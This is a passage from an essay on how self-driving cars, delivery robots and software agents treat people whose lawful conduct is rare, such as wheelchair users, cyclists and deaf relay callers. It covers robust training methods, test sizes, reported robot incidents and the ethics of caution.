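In a safety model, the bound on movement determines both what counts as foreseeable and which precautions the car must take. The car must avoid colliding with anyone who moves within the bound, whatever the delay, but it takes no precautions against movement beyond it, even easy ones. An engineer worried about delay therefore has a reason to lower the bound, and may call a lawful movement unforeseeable when the real difficulty is that allowing for it would slow the car down.

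Expense can be a legitimate reason to neglect a small risk under *Wagon Mound*, but a developer who relies on it should say so. For each limit, the developer could record which lawful movements fall outside it, roughly how many people move that way, and how much delay a higher limit would cause. If one of those people were later hurt, a court could examine the decision directly.

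## Training and testing for people who seldom appear in the data

Developers need recordings of wheelchair users to set a separate movement bound for them, and most methods of training a system to handle them better also require such recordings. Developers can give the few existing examples more weight in training or obtain new ones. Checking whether either step worked requires more encounters with wheelchair users than ordinary testing provides.

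### Making rare examples count for more

In ordinary training, a group counts in proportion to its share of the data. Reweighting lets the developer choose how much each group counts. If a group makes up 0.2% of encounters and the developer gives it the same total weight as everybody else combined, each of its examples counts 499 times as much as an example from outside the group.

Suppose there are 5,000 recorded encounters, ten of them with people who push their wheelchairs backwards. Giving the two groups equal total weight makes the average error about as unreliable as one calculated from 40 equally weighted encounters. One wrong label among the ten then counts as much as 499 wrong labels among the rest. A large network can also memorise the ten recordings, and may learn to recognise a red chair or a particular street instead of the backward movement.

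Reweighting can't separate people who look the same to the predictor. In the earlier example, a predictor with a single image did best by forecasting that every wheelchair user would be 1.47 metres in front of her starting point. If the two directions of travel have equal weight, the best single forecast is

0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0 metres,

which is wrong by 1.5 metres for everybody. A predictor that gives several paths would do better, because it would assign 50% to each direction and the backward path would survive when the software discards unlikely ones. But 50% is far above the true frequency, so a planner that took it literally would often brake for people who were rolling forwards.

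Group distributionally robust optimisation adjusts the weights automatically. If E₁(θ), E₂(θ) and so on are the errors for each group when the model has parameters θ, the method looks for

min over θ of max over g of E_g(θ),

the model whose worst-served group does best. During training, the software keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest error.

Suppose two models each face 100,000 encounters, 200 of them with the rare group. Model A has the error rates of the earlier example, 40% for the rare group and 1% for everyone else, and makes 1,078 errors. Model B has error rates of 15% and 1.5%, and makes 1,527 errors. Ordinary training would favour A because it makes fewer errors overall, while worst-group training would favour B because it makes fewer errors with the rare group. If B's extra errors are mostly unnecessary braking, B is probably the better choice,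 but if they are as dangerous as the errors it avoids, B will hurt more people.

The method needs a list of groups and a label for every person in the training data, and anybody outside the listed groups gets no special protection. A finer list leaves few examples in each group. For example, six mobility aids, four ways of propelling them, day or night, and a clear or partly hidden view make 96 groups. A model that gets two out of ten examples wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the group that looks worst may only look that way by chance. Once the network has memorised a group's ten clips, its training error on them is zero, so the method moves on to other groups even though the car may still fail with the next wheelchair user it meets.

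Tail-risk training does not need group labels. It minimises the average error over the worst share α of encounters, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. No group that makes up at least α of the encounters can have a higher average error than this, since the worst encounters are at least as bad as any other set of that size. The method therefore protects even groups that nobody has identified, provided that α is small enough. With model A and α at 1%, failures with the rare group would make up only about 7% of the tail if all failures were equally bad. To be sure of covering the group, α has to be 0.2% or less.

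In the collection of 5,000 encounters, that leaves ten to learn from. Some of those will be annotation mistakes, so someone has to check the worst cases before the network trains on them.

### Finding, recruiting and simulating people

A fleet may already have more examples in its recordings. The chief executive of Motional, a robotaxi company, said that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful (Tech Brew, 2026), and the company has built a machine-learning system called Omnitag to search for that data. Such searches depend on someone knowing what to look for. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) found failures without labels by training two models on the same task in different ways and examining where they disagreed. Most of the failures were in seemingly normal situations. However, if both models have learned that wheelchair users roll forwards,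 they will make the same mistake about the woman who doesn't, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Developers can also pay people to travel past a recording car on a closed road, in their own wheelchairs and moving as they usually do. The participants consent, and the labels are reliable because participants can explain what they are doing. Thirty people making ten trips each would supply 300 recordings, though perhaps only thirty ways of moving. The recordings would also leave out dangerous encounters, because no responsible developer would ask a participant to come out eight metres in front of a moving car.

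Simulation can supply the dangerous situations, which is why Bogdoll used it. Developers can check a simulator against reality where good records exist. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulated roundabout that produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real one, with similar proportions of each crash type and severity. The real figures for type and severity came from police reports, which often don't identify wheelchair users, so developers couldn't easily make the same check for them.

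Generated images are the weakest of these substitutes. They could help train a detector on more kinds of wheelchair in more kinds of light. But image generators also learn from typical pictures, and still images are little help with predicting motion.

Moura objects to treating more data as the whole answer. He argues that disabled people are already under excessive surveillance, and that detailed records of their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Rare movement makes this worse, because people can recognise the only woman in town who travels backwards even if her face is blurred. Yet he also says that developers cannot find disability-related failures unless their datasets identify disabled people accurately. Developers could limit this conflict by recording only what a driver would need to know, such as the type of wheelchair and how its user propels it, and never a diagnosis.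 Moura also wants data about places, such as the location of dropped kerbs, which would help software judge whether a pavement is usable and can be collected without watching anyone.

He also calls for standards to stop developers using synthetic data as a substitute for better real data. A company could otherwise generate data on a million simulated wheelchair users without meeting any real ones. Simulation spares participants danger and provides more variety than thirty people can. These are good reasons to simulate the traffic and the light around a person, but not to invent how she moves. Developers could record participants' movements, place the recordings in simulated streets and ask the participants whether the result looks right.

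### Near misses and the Michigan studies

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes how rarely safety-critical events occur among an enormous number of possible situations, a problem that researchers at the University of Michigan have studied for several years. Their work concerns rare danger, but a person's conduct can be rare and pose no danger if the car handles it properly.

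The group's 2023 method changes the test without changing the car. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues surrounded the car with simulated vehicles that mostly drove like recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. To train such networks, the researchers removed every moment without a significant chance of a crash from the training data, which eliminated 99.3% of the time steps in one comparison.

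Crashes then happen far more often than on real roads, so the researchers correct for it. A crash in a sequence of events x counts as

P(x) ÷ q(x)

crashes, where P(x) is the probability of that sequence in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. A sequence that is 20,000 times as likely in the test as on the road counts as one 20,000th of a crash. On a simulated two-lane highway, the uncorrected rate was 3.21 crashes per 1,000 tests, against 1.58 per 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic, and the corrected estimates agreed with the ordinary ones. The number of tests needed for a reasonably precise estimate fell from 190 million to 91,000. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough.

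This is an impressive way to estimate an overall crash rate, but it gives little weight to people whose conduct is rare. P(x) comes from recorded traffic, so if nobody in the recordings travels backwards, P(x) is zero and a crash with such a person adds nothing to the estimate. If a few people do, their crashes count in proportion to their numbers. The experiments also simulated no road users other than vehicles.

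The filter could also cause trouble. It removes moments with a low calculated risk of a crash, although *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from Mcity, the university's test centre, describes it as removing long spans in which people behave in "responsible, expected ways". If the risk calculation assumed that a woman at the kerb would roll the way she faces, the filter could discard the moment just before she pushed off into the lane.

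The group has since applied the idea to training. In University of Michigan Engineering's July 2026 announcement, *Self-driving cars*, Mcity director Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers train a car to fix one failure and then another appears. His team trained on both near misses and crashes. Near-miss data contain a response that worked, because the car got through the dangerous situation. Liu also says that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. At Mcity, this training achieved a "90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance".

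Neither the announcement nor the shorter *Self-driving cars*, from CCAT, a transport research centre at the university, defines safety performance. The most likely meaning is that the crash rate fell by 90%, since the 2023 work measured safety by crash rates, but a photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%", which suggests a best result. The study appeared in Nature Communications. *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), a code release from the same laboratory, probably accompanies it. Neither announcement gives separate results for pedestrians or wheelchair users.

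The benefit for the woman in the wheelchair would also depend on what counts as a near miss. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a time to collision of less than 1.5 seconds, where time to collision is the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. If the woman is waiting at the kerb, about to push off, she is not yet on a collision course, so a car that speeds past her does not count as a near miss.

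The same paper calls a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². Stopping from 20 mph (8.9 m/s) within 8 metres requires braking at 8.9² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 5 m/s², if the brakes respond at once. By that measure, a car that hit the woman as she came out 8 metres ahead would have failed, although a human driver with a one-second reaction time could not have stopped in time.

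Near-miss training might help more if the simulated people were designed to challenge the agent. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes a method that trains the car and the simulated vehicles in turn, so that the vehicles keep producing situations near the limit of what the car can handle. Developers could do the same with simulated wheelchair users and cyclists, limiting them to lawful movements that real people can make.

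### A guarantee for each group

A predictor can also give a range around its forecast, wide enough to contain the person's true position 95% of the time. Conformal prediction is a simple way to set the radius of this range. The developer keeps n encounters out of training, measures how far each forecast was from the person's true position, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the error at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. If that error is 0.6 metres, the software allows 0.6 metres around every forecast. The range will contain the next person's position with a probability of at least 95%, if she comes from the same mix of people as those in the held-out encounters.

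That is a promise about the mix. Suppose that people who travel backwards make up 0.2% of encounters and the range never contains them, while it contains everyone else 95.2% of the time. The overall rate is

0.002 × 0% + 0.998 × 95.2% = 95.0%,

so the guarantee holds even though it is worthless to them. Any group that makes up less than 5% of encounters could be in this position.

Equalised coverage does the calculation separately for each group. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), who credit the method to Romano and colleagues, used it in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* to predict how far a vehicle with faulty steering or motors would stray from its planned path. Their groups were conditions of the vehicle, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Those who travel backwards might get a range of three metres instead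 of 0.6, and the car would have to leave that much more room.

The method needs at least 19 examples from each group. With 19, the width is the largest of the 19 errors. With 18, the formula would use the 19th error, which doesn't exist, so the range has no limit. An unlimited range is correct here because the developer has too little data to promise anything, and the car should fall back on physical limits to how far a person could move. Even 19 is a bare minimum, since about one such set in twenty would give a range that contains the person less than 85% of the time. The car also has to put each person in the right group as it drives.

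### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a car mishandles a share p of its encounters with some group. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect record, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p this is very nearly

p = 3 ÷ n.

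After 300 encounters without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If the group is one person in 500, as registered blind people were in Britain at the time of *Haley*, a tester who didn't select pedestrians would need about 150,000 to get 300 encounters with the group. If one of n encounters fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would need roughly 475 encounters, or 237,000 pedestrians, to show that the rate is below 1%.

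A 1% failure rate is a lenient standard. A wheelchair user who meets 20 of the fleet's cars a week would meet one that mishandles the encounter about once every five weeks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes ten times as many encounters as showing that it is below 1%.

Large general tests include too few people from a small group to reach these numbers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes about 3,500 simulated runs around Mcity's roads, which took 936 hours and revealed several types of crash. If each run had included one pedestrian chosen at random, about seven would have belonged to a group of one in 500. Seven encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 35%.

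The encounters also have to be independent. Driving past the same woman on the same street 300 times is closer to one test than to 300, and repeating an identical simulation adds no information. If a car encounters 30 people ten times each and its failures depend entirely on who the person is, the tester has only 30 independent results. Even if the car never fails in these encounters, the tester can rule out only that it would fail with more than about 10% of such people.

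A targeted test needs 300 encounters, compared with 150,000 for a random one, because the tester chooses whom the car meets. A large fleet would pass 150,000 pedestrians within days, and its records are the best check on a car already in service. But those records don't exist before launch, and after launch the first failures affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

### A test programme

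The Michigan group's own assessment combines set scenarios with a drive through simulated traffic. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that predetermined scenarios are not enough without an overall crash rate. They are right about traffic as a whole, but for small groups an overall crash rate is not enough without the scenarios. A programme for permitted but rare conduct might begin with these:

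| Conduct | People and equipment | What the tester varies |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling along the road past a blocked pavement | Manual wheelchair pushed by hand; manual wheelchair pushed backwards by foot; powered wheelchair; mobility scooter | Distance from the kerb, direction of travel, light |
| Coming out from behind a parked vehicle | The same four, and a person with a walking frame | Height of the vehicle, distance and speed of the car |
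| Crossing slowly or pausing halfway | Walking frame; crutches; white cane; guide dog | Length of the pause, width of the road, other traffic |
| Riding in the middle of the lane | Upright bicycle; recumbent; handcycle; cargo bicycle | Width of the lane, speed, vehicles behind |
| Getting off a bicycle and pushing it across the road | Cyclist on foot | Place and moment of getting off |

That makes 18 combinations, or 5,400 encounters at 300 per combination. Most could take place in simulation, using participants' recorded movements. A smaller number should take place on a track, with the car's real sensors and a remotely controlled wheelchair carrying a dummy, because a simulator that supplies the car with everyone's position does not test detection.

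For every encounter, the tester should record when the car detected the person, how it labelled them, whether its forecast included the position they reached, and how much room it left. Otherwise a car that predicted the wrong direction would pass whenever the person happened to stop in time. The tester should withhold some of the combinations from the developer, so that the car can't pass just because it was trained on them. Because of Liu's seesaw problem, the tester should repeat the whole set after each significant software update, including the combinations the car has already passed.

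Moura asks for disabled people, including those with no professional credentials in the field, to take part in audits alongside outside experts. They could begin by correcting the table, which lists only conduct that somebody has already noticed. Some sessions should have no script. Participants would make an ordinary journey in their own way, and the tester would add any missing conduct to the table.

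## Respect beyond avoiding collisions, and what caution costs

A car could detect everyone in such a test programme, predict their behaviour correctly and leave them enough room, and still discourage some of them from using the street by sounding its horn at them or stopping where they need to go.

### Four tests

An agent respects a person's permitted conduct if it does not:

1. injure them, whether by hitting them or by causing somebody else to;
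2. obstruct them, by closing off a route that they are entitled and able to use;
3. pressure them to stop what they are doing;
4. make them justify themselves, by explaining or proving why they act as they do, before it allows for them.

Negligence law mainly covers injury. The other three tests would give people claims, in Hohfeld's sense, that the law only partly recognises, so these tests need a separate justification. One justification is that people who are obstructed or pressured on every journey will travel less. They then become rarer in the training data and can make little use of tenBroek's right to be in the streets.

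Suppose a cyclist is riding in the middle of a narrow lane, as Rule 213 of the Highway Code tells drivers to expect. She slows for a junction. A driverless car behind her stops at a safe distance and sounds its horn.

By sounding its horn, the car has put pressure on the cyclist to move over. It has not injured her, although a sudden noise can make a cyclist swerve. The car is behind her, so it does not obstruct her, and she has not been asked for her reasons. In Great Britain, using the horn this way was probably also illegal, because Rule 112 forbids drivers to use the horn while stationary unless another road user poses a danger.

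Using the horn is fair when the car can't resolve the conflict by waiting. If its brakes failed, for example, a blast might save her life. But if the car could wait, the horn only shifts the burden of the conflict onto her. Driving a metre behind her back wheel also does this, even without the horn.

The test about justification matters more when a company offers disabled people a way to identify themselves. Gioino (2026) reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* that the robot company Coco is sending data from its deliveries to BlindSquare, an app that alerts blind users to hazards on the pavement. This data sharing is useful and requires nothing of people without the app. The arrangement would fail the test if Coco's robots gave extra room only to people who had the app.

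### Delivery robots that blocked or struck people

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was sitting on the kerb ramp on the far side. In her account, excerpted by the disability journalism centre NCDJ, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She escaped by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

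The robot had hit nobody, so a count of collisions would miss the incident. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* that some people who replied to her online accused her of "whining" because she "was not hit by a car".

The obstruction seems to have resulted from where the robots normally waited. Ackerman said they used the ramp while waiting to cross, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The Spoon reported that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier the same month. The university paused testing, but the robots were back by Friday, according to Martines in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*.

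In West Hollywood on 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then came to a sudden full stop, its fail-safe state, and he ran into it as he accelerated to get round. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes Serve's explanation that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield "instead caused the robot to impede their way".

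Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step the same way several times. The same thing can happen at higher speed between a person and a robot if the robot keeps revising its prediction of which side the person will choose and the person keeps responding to the robot. Stopping is then a poor fail-safe, because the person may already have committed to a path through the spot where the robot stops. Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision. After he posted a video of the collision, strangers accused him of staging it for money, and he received death threats.

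Beeping at people does not necessarily keep a robot from hitting them. In *What I learned from getting bodied by a robot*, von Csefalvay (2023) describes a robot in an airport lounge that beeped at him in his wheelchair and then drove into him.

The incidents reported in 2026 mostly involved people whom the reports don't describe as disabled:

- At the end of August several Coco robots clustered on a Chicago pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them reroute at the same time, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner filmed them, but a wheelchair user might have had to turn back.
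- A councillor in Glendale, California, described a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, MyJoyOnline reported. A campaigner in Chicago said that people there often step into the street to let robots pass.
- In Tallinn on 26 October a robot entered a crossing against a red light and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot drove away.

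KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) also reported that summer on a lawsuit over an earlier injury. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, Trudy Perez alleges that in 2023, when she was a 73-year-old parking attendant, a Starship robot crossed in front of her and abruptly reversed into her as she tried to walk behind it.

These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, across nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. But observers on a university campus in Arizona in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians in five days, and another 60 interactions of moderate risk, Policy Options reports. The observers blamed the robots for most of them. The two counts involved different robots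 and places, and they also measured different things. A company's incident log is unlikely to include somebody who had to wait in the road for a ramp to clear.

### What people with mobility disabilities asked for

Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight roboticists, then held four workshops that paired people from the two groups. The disabled participants felt that robots would make them compete for space on the pavement. The roboticists said that companies often dealt with accessibility only after something had gone wrong. Both groups wanted accessibility to be part of the design from the beginning.

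The interviewees were fairly young, averaging 32.5 years old, and judged the robots from pictures and videos. An older person who has met a robot on a narrow pavement might have other priorities. Still, the interviewees' worry about space is consistent with *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett and Ackerman, 2021), which, according to Han and colleagues' summary, found that robots can bring back barriers that disabled people had long fought to remove.

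Participants saw uses for robots as well as problems. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the pairs thought of machines that could clear snow, help at crossings or report blocked paths. A driverless car could also use a report of a blocked path as a sign that people may be using the road there.

In a passage that Kalbag quotes in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman writes that the burden of change should not fall on the bystander. Chaney asked Serve for an accessibility council. Both requests are about who has to notice the problem, and a company can meet them only by looking for obstruction before anyone complains.

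### The freezing robot problem

In a dense enough crowd, a robot that has to avoid every place where each person might go finds no safe path and stops, although people walk through such crowds all the time. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Robots that use set-based prediction are especially prone to it because the predicted set includes every position a person could reach.

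A robot 0.6 metres wide might meet two people walking side by side towards it on a pavement 2.4 metres wide. One person takes up the strip between 0.3 and 0.9 metres from the wall, and the other takes up the strip between 1.3 and 1.9 metres. If each could drift half a metre either way before they meet the robot, the strips they might occupy run from 0 to 1.4 metres and from 0.8 to 2.4 metres. Together these cover the whole pavement, so the robot freezes.

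Better predictions would not be enough. Even if the robot knew that both people would walk perfectly straight, the widest gap would be the half metre beside the kerb, and it needs 0.6. But if the person nearer the kerb moved over by 20 centimetres, it would fit. Trautman and Krause argued that people get through crowds in just this way, by making room for each other. Their model therefore predicts everyone's path jointly with the robot's. In simplified form, it scores a combination of paths as

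p(robot's path) × p(path 1) × p(path 2) × … × ψ,

where each p is how likely that path is on its own, and ψ falls towards zero if any two paths come too close. Combinations in which somebody moves over a little score well, and the robot follows its own part of the best one.

This describes most encounters well, but it assumes the other person will cooperate. A woman pushing her wheelchair backwards along the pavement has her back to the robot and may not know it is there. Somebody with a walking frame may see it but be unable to step aside. If the model learned from people who nearly always made room, it will predict that these two will too.

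The data would encourage that expectation. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. People consistently gave way and the robots rarely did, so a robot trained on those two weeks would learn to expect pedestrians to move. The robots prompted people by playing a car-horn sound or a polite recorded request to pass. Even a polite request fails the test about pressure if the robot could have waited.

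A safer use of the idea is to let the robot seek cooperation without depending on it. It could start along a path that requires the other person to move over, but only if it can still pull in somewhere harmless when she doesn't. A kerb ramp would not qualify, because a robot stopped there would block the next wheelchair user.

### Whether people will exploit cautious vehicles

In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to argue that people may take advantage of cars that always yield. He compared crossing the road to a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. As TransportXtra reports it, pedestrians now hold back because a driver might not see them or might not believe that they will step out. A driverless car that always stops cannot make a pedestrian give way.

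Let g be what a pedestrian gains by crossing at once, L the loss if a car hits her, and p the chance that the car fails to stop. She steps out if

g > p × L.

Suppose that g is 1 and L is a million. If one human driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, p × L is 10, which is more than g, so she waits. If only one driverless car in ten million would fail to stop, p × L is 0.1, which is less than g, so she goes.

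Millard-Ball described three possible results. Pedestrians and cyclists might take over city streets, with cars crawling among them. Governments might fence pedestrians off from busy roads. Or travellers might give up on slow driverless cars and drive themselves.

Some of the behaviour he predicts is not exploitation. His examples include cyclists who "take the lane" and parents who let children play in residential streets. The cyclists, at least, would be doing something British rules already allow, and if fear has kept it rare, more of it would be a benefit.

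Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, tested the prediction during a 2018 trial in Greenwich, London. Four driverless pods carried passengers at about 9 mph through a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers discreetly recorded 66 people crossing the pods' path and 264 meeting or passing a pod.

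The crossings give the prediction some support. Only 11% of people waited for the pod, whereas 35–40% had waited for vehicles in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. But 41% walked behind the pod, and 48% crossed in front. About half of that last group, roughly 17 people, set off when the pod was no more than 10 metres away. At 9 mph, a pod covers that distance in 2.4 seconds, slightly less than the 2.6 seconds an average adult needs to cross its lane.

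The other encounters suggest the opposite. When a pod came towards them, 95% of people moved aside, as did 73% of those approached from behind. Without pods, most people had walked down the middle or spread out across the space. Researchers saw only two people try to communicate with a pod, and both delayed it. One man deliberately stayed in front of it and eventually let it through with an angry gesture. Another pressed his face to its window in apparent delight.

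Hulse concluded that people were not taking undue risks. That seems right for those few weeks, but the pods were slow, unfamiliar and had a steward on board, so the trial is a weak test of how people will treat cars they have known for ten years, as she accepts. Her sample also included few of the people who matter most here, since only one of the 530 people observed (200 of them before the trial) used a mobility aid.

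The Seoul case also complicates the argument. People got out of the way of a knee-high robot, perhaps from habit or politeness, though it was hardly a deadly threat. They were less deferential when it was parked, and some opened its food compartment.

Even if exploitation grows, making cars less predictable would be a bad response. Fear deters people only if p stays high enough, so cars must sometimes hit someone. This would also endanger people who step out by mistake or cannot hurry. A city could instead fine the few people who block cars for fun.

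### Rear-end crashes and delay

Caution can injure people outside the encounter. Millard-Ball said that nearly all the crashes involving Google's early self-driving cars happened when the car stopped for a pedestrian and surprised the driver behind. Those drivers may have been following too closely, but their passengers could still be hurt. The bus passengers in Tallinn were hurt without a rear-end crash.

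Stationary vehicles also block others. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which city leaders in Austin said Waymo's cars had obstructed emergency crews, including at a mass shooting. It also mentions a cyclist's lawsuit alleging brain and spinal injuries from a collision with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its rides.

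Ordinary delay is less serious but more common. A car that follows a cyclist at 12 mph for 200 metres, on a road where it could do 20, loses about 15 seconds. If four more cars are stuck behind it, the five lose about 75 seconds in total.

### Trading convenience against access

On one view, the burden on many people may limit what a city or company does for a few. The Hand formula and much transport planning work this way. Small delays add up, and some fall on people with few alternatives. Hulse points out that shuttle pods could take less mobile people to a station, but would serve them worse if the pods always yielded.

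The opposing view is that everyone has an equal freedom to use public space, and nobody may gain convenience by reducing someone else's share of that freedom. Dorfman makes this kind of argument in defending the law's allowances for disabled claimants. Ackerman puts it more bluntly: "A solution that works for most at the expense of another is not enough."

The trouble with adding up convenience is that it makes the cyclist's freedom depend on how many people are behind her. If each driver's 15-second delay is valued at 5p and the harm to her of being pressed off the road at £20, she may keep her place in the lane until 400 drivers have been delayed, and then she should give way. Her permission would be weakest in the rush hour, when she most needs to get to work. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a television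 engineer is in severe pain, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon held that we should rescue him however many are watching.

But the equal-freedom view can't ignore every burden on other people, because ambulance patients and disabled passengers also have claims to safety and access. It seems best to weigh injuries against injuries and lost access against lost access, and to let convenience decide only between arrangements that leave everyone equally free. On that basis, the cyclist keeps the lane however long the queue, but a car should pull over for an ambulance even if a passer-by then has to wait.

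The hardest case is one where self-driving cars would save some people but kill others. In *Self-driving vehicles*, written for the charity Cycling UK, Geffen describes the industry's argument that holding back cars slightly safer than human drivers would lead to more deaths. He replies that average safety could improve because the people inside the cars are safer, while pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people face more danger. Waymo's figures suggest that the danger has not increased for pedestrians as a whole, but they don't show whether it has for wheelchair users. If some groups did face more danger, equal freedom would be a weaker answer than it is to a 15-second delay, because the people saved have as much at stake as the people killed. Geffen proposes starting with motorways, which avoids part of the choice because few people there are on foot.

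### Making the conflict smaller

Many of these conflicts can be avoided with less sacrifice than people assume when they argue about them. A robot that waited one metre to the side of a kerb ramp would lose perhaps a second on each crossing, and saving that second could not reasonably justify leaving Ackerman in the road.

Slower approach speeds add more delay, but they can be selective. Passing the parked van at 10 mph instead of 20 over 30 metres takes an extra 3.4 seconds, plus a little for braking and accelerating. Doing so at 40 parked vehicles would add more than two minutes to a journey, so the car could slow down only where a vehicle blocks the pavement. Serve already varies its robots' speed by place. It slowed them near bus shelters after one smashed a shelter in Chicago in March 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).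 It could also slow them near kerb ramps.

Yielding early reduces the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a human driver is following the car at 20 mph, reacts after one second and can brake at 7 m/s². If the car also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 8.9 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², 2.6 metres is enough. The gentler stop takes 13.3 metres instead of 5.7, so the car has to start braking sooner, which also lets the pedestrian see that it is giving way.

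Wider gaps are harder to leave on a narrow pavement, so a robot needs to give way before the narrow part begins. If a wheelchair user is coming towards it at one metre a second through a ten-metre stretch beside scaffolding, the robot can wait ten seconds before entering, well to one side. It should choose that side early and keep to it, because the robot Chaney met kept moving and he could not tell where it would leave him room. Hulse found that people passing a pod strongly preferred the open side of the path to the side with a hoarding, so the robot should keep to the side next to the wall.

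## Software agents and people who act unusually

A software agent that misjudges someone who acts unusually can hang up on them, freeze their account or report them, whereas a car can run them over. The software agent's harms fall mostly under two of the four tests of respect, those about obstructing people and making them justify themselves. A software agent also has more time than a car. A car has a second or two to respond to a woman coming out from behind a van, but a bank's agent can usually ask a customer a question before deciding.

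### A call through a relay operator

When a deaf man phones his bank through a relay service, the bank hears a stranger speaking for him, with gaps between the answers. He may type to an operator or use video relay, in which he signs to an interpreter over a video link and the interpreter speaks to the bank (US Federal Communications Commission, quoted in National Association of the Deaf, *TRS Businesses*, 2020).

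Human staff have trouble with relay calls too. SMCCCD's *Best Practices for Answering Calls from a Relay Service*, written for employees of a California college district, warns them not to mistake these calls for telemarketing or spam and hang up. It tells them to listen for an opening such as "Hello. This is the relay service".

An agent could make the same mistake even if it heard every word correctly. Suppose it ends any call after ten seconds of silence. A man who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds for a 20-word answer, so the agent would hang up before he finished. If the bank identifies customers by their voices, the agent would check the operator's voice, and a different operator may take his next call. A filter for synthetic voices would block people who use phone software that speaks the words they type, such as Live Relay, a research project described in Google's *Easier phone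 calls without voice or hearing*.

To solve these problems, the developer has to make the agent recognise the announcement, wait longer for answers and accept some other proof of identity, since better speech recognition would solve none of them.

American law already requires much of this. According to the National Association of the Deaf, the FCC has reminded businesses that take telephone orders from the public that they cannot refuse orders placed through a relay service and must handle these calls like any others. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act also require automated answering systems to allow effective real-time communication with relay users. In Hohfeld's terms, the deaf caller therefore has a claim against the business as well as a liberty to call it. The business can hardly say it didn't know the call was relayed, since the operator normally announces the service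 at the start.

### A caller whose speech the software mishears

Dysarthria is a group of disorders in which damage to the control of the speech muscles makes words slurred, slow or uneven. A caller with dysarthria may speak for herself, and here the difficulty does begin with recognition. Researchers usually measure it by the word error rate,

(S + D + I) ÷ N,

where S is the number of words the software replaces with wrong ones, D the number it drops, I the number it adds, and N the number actually spoken.

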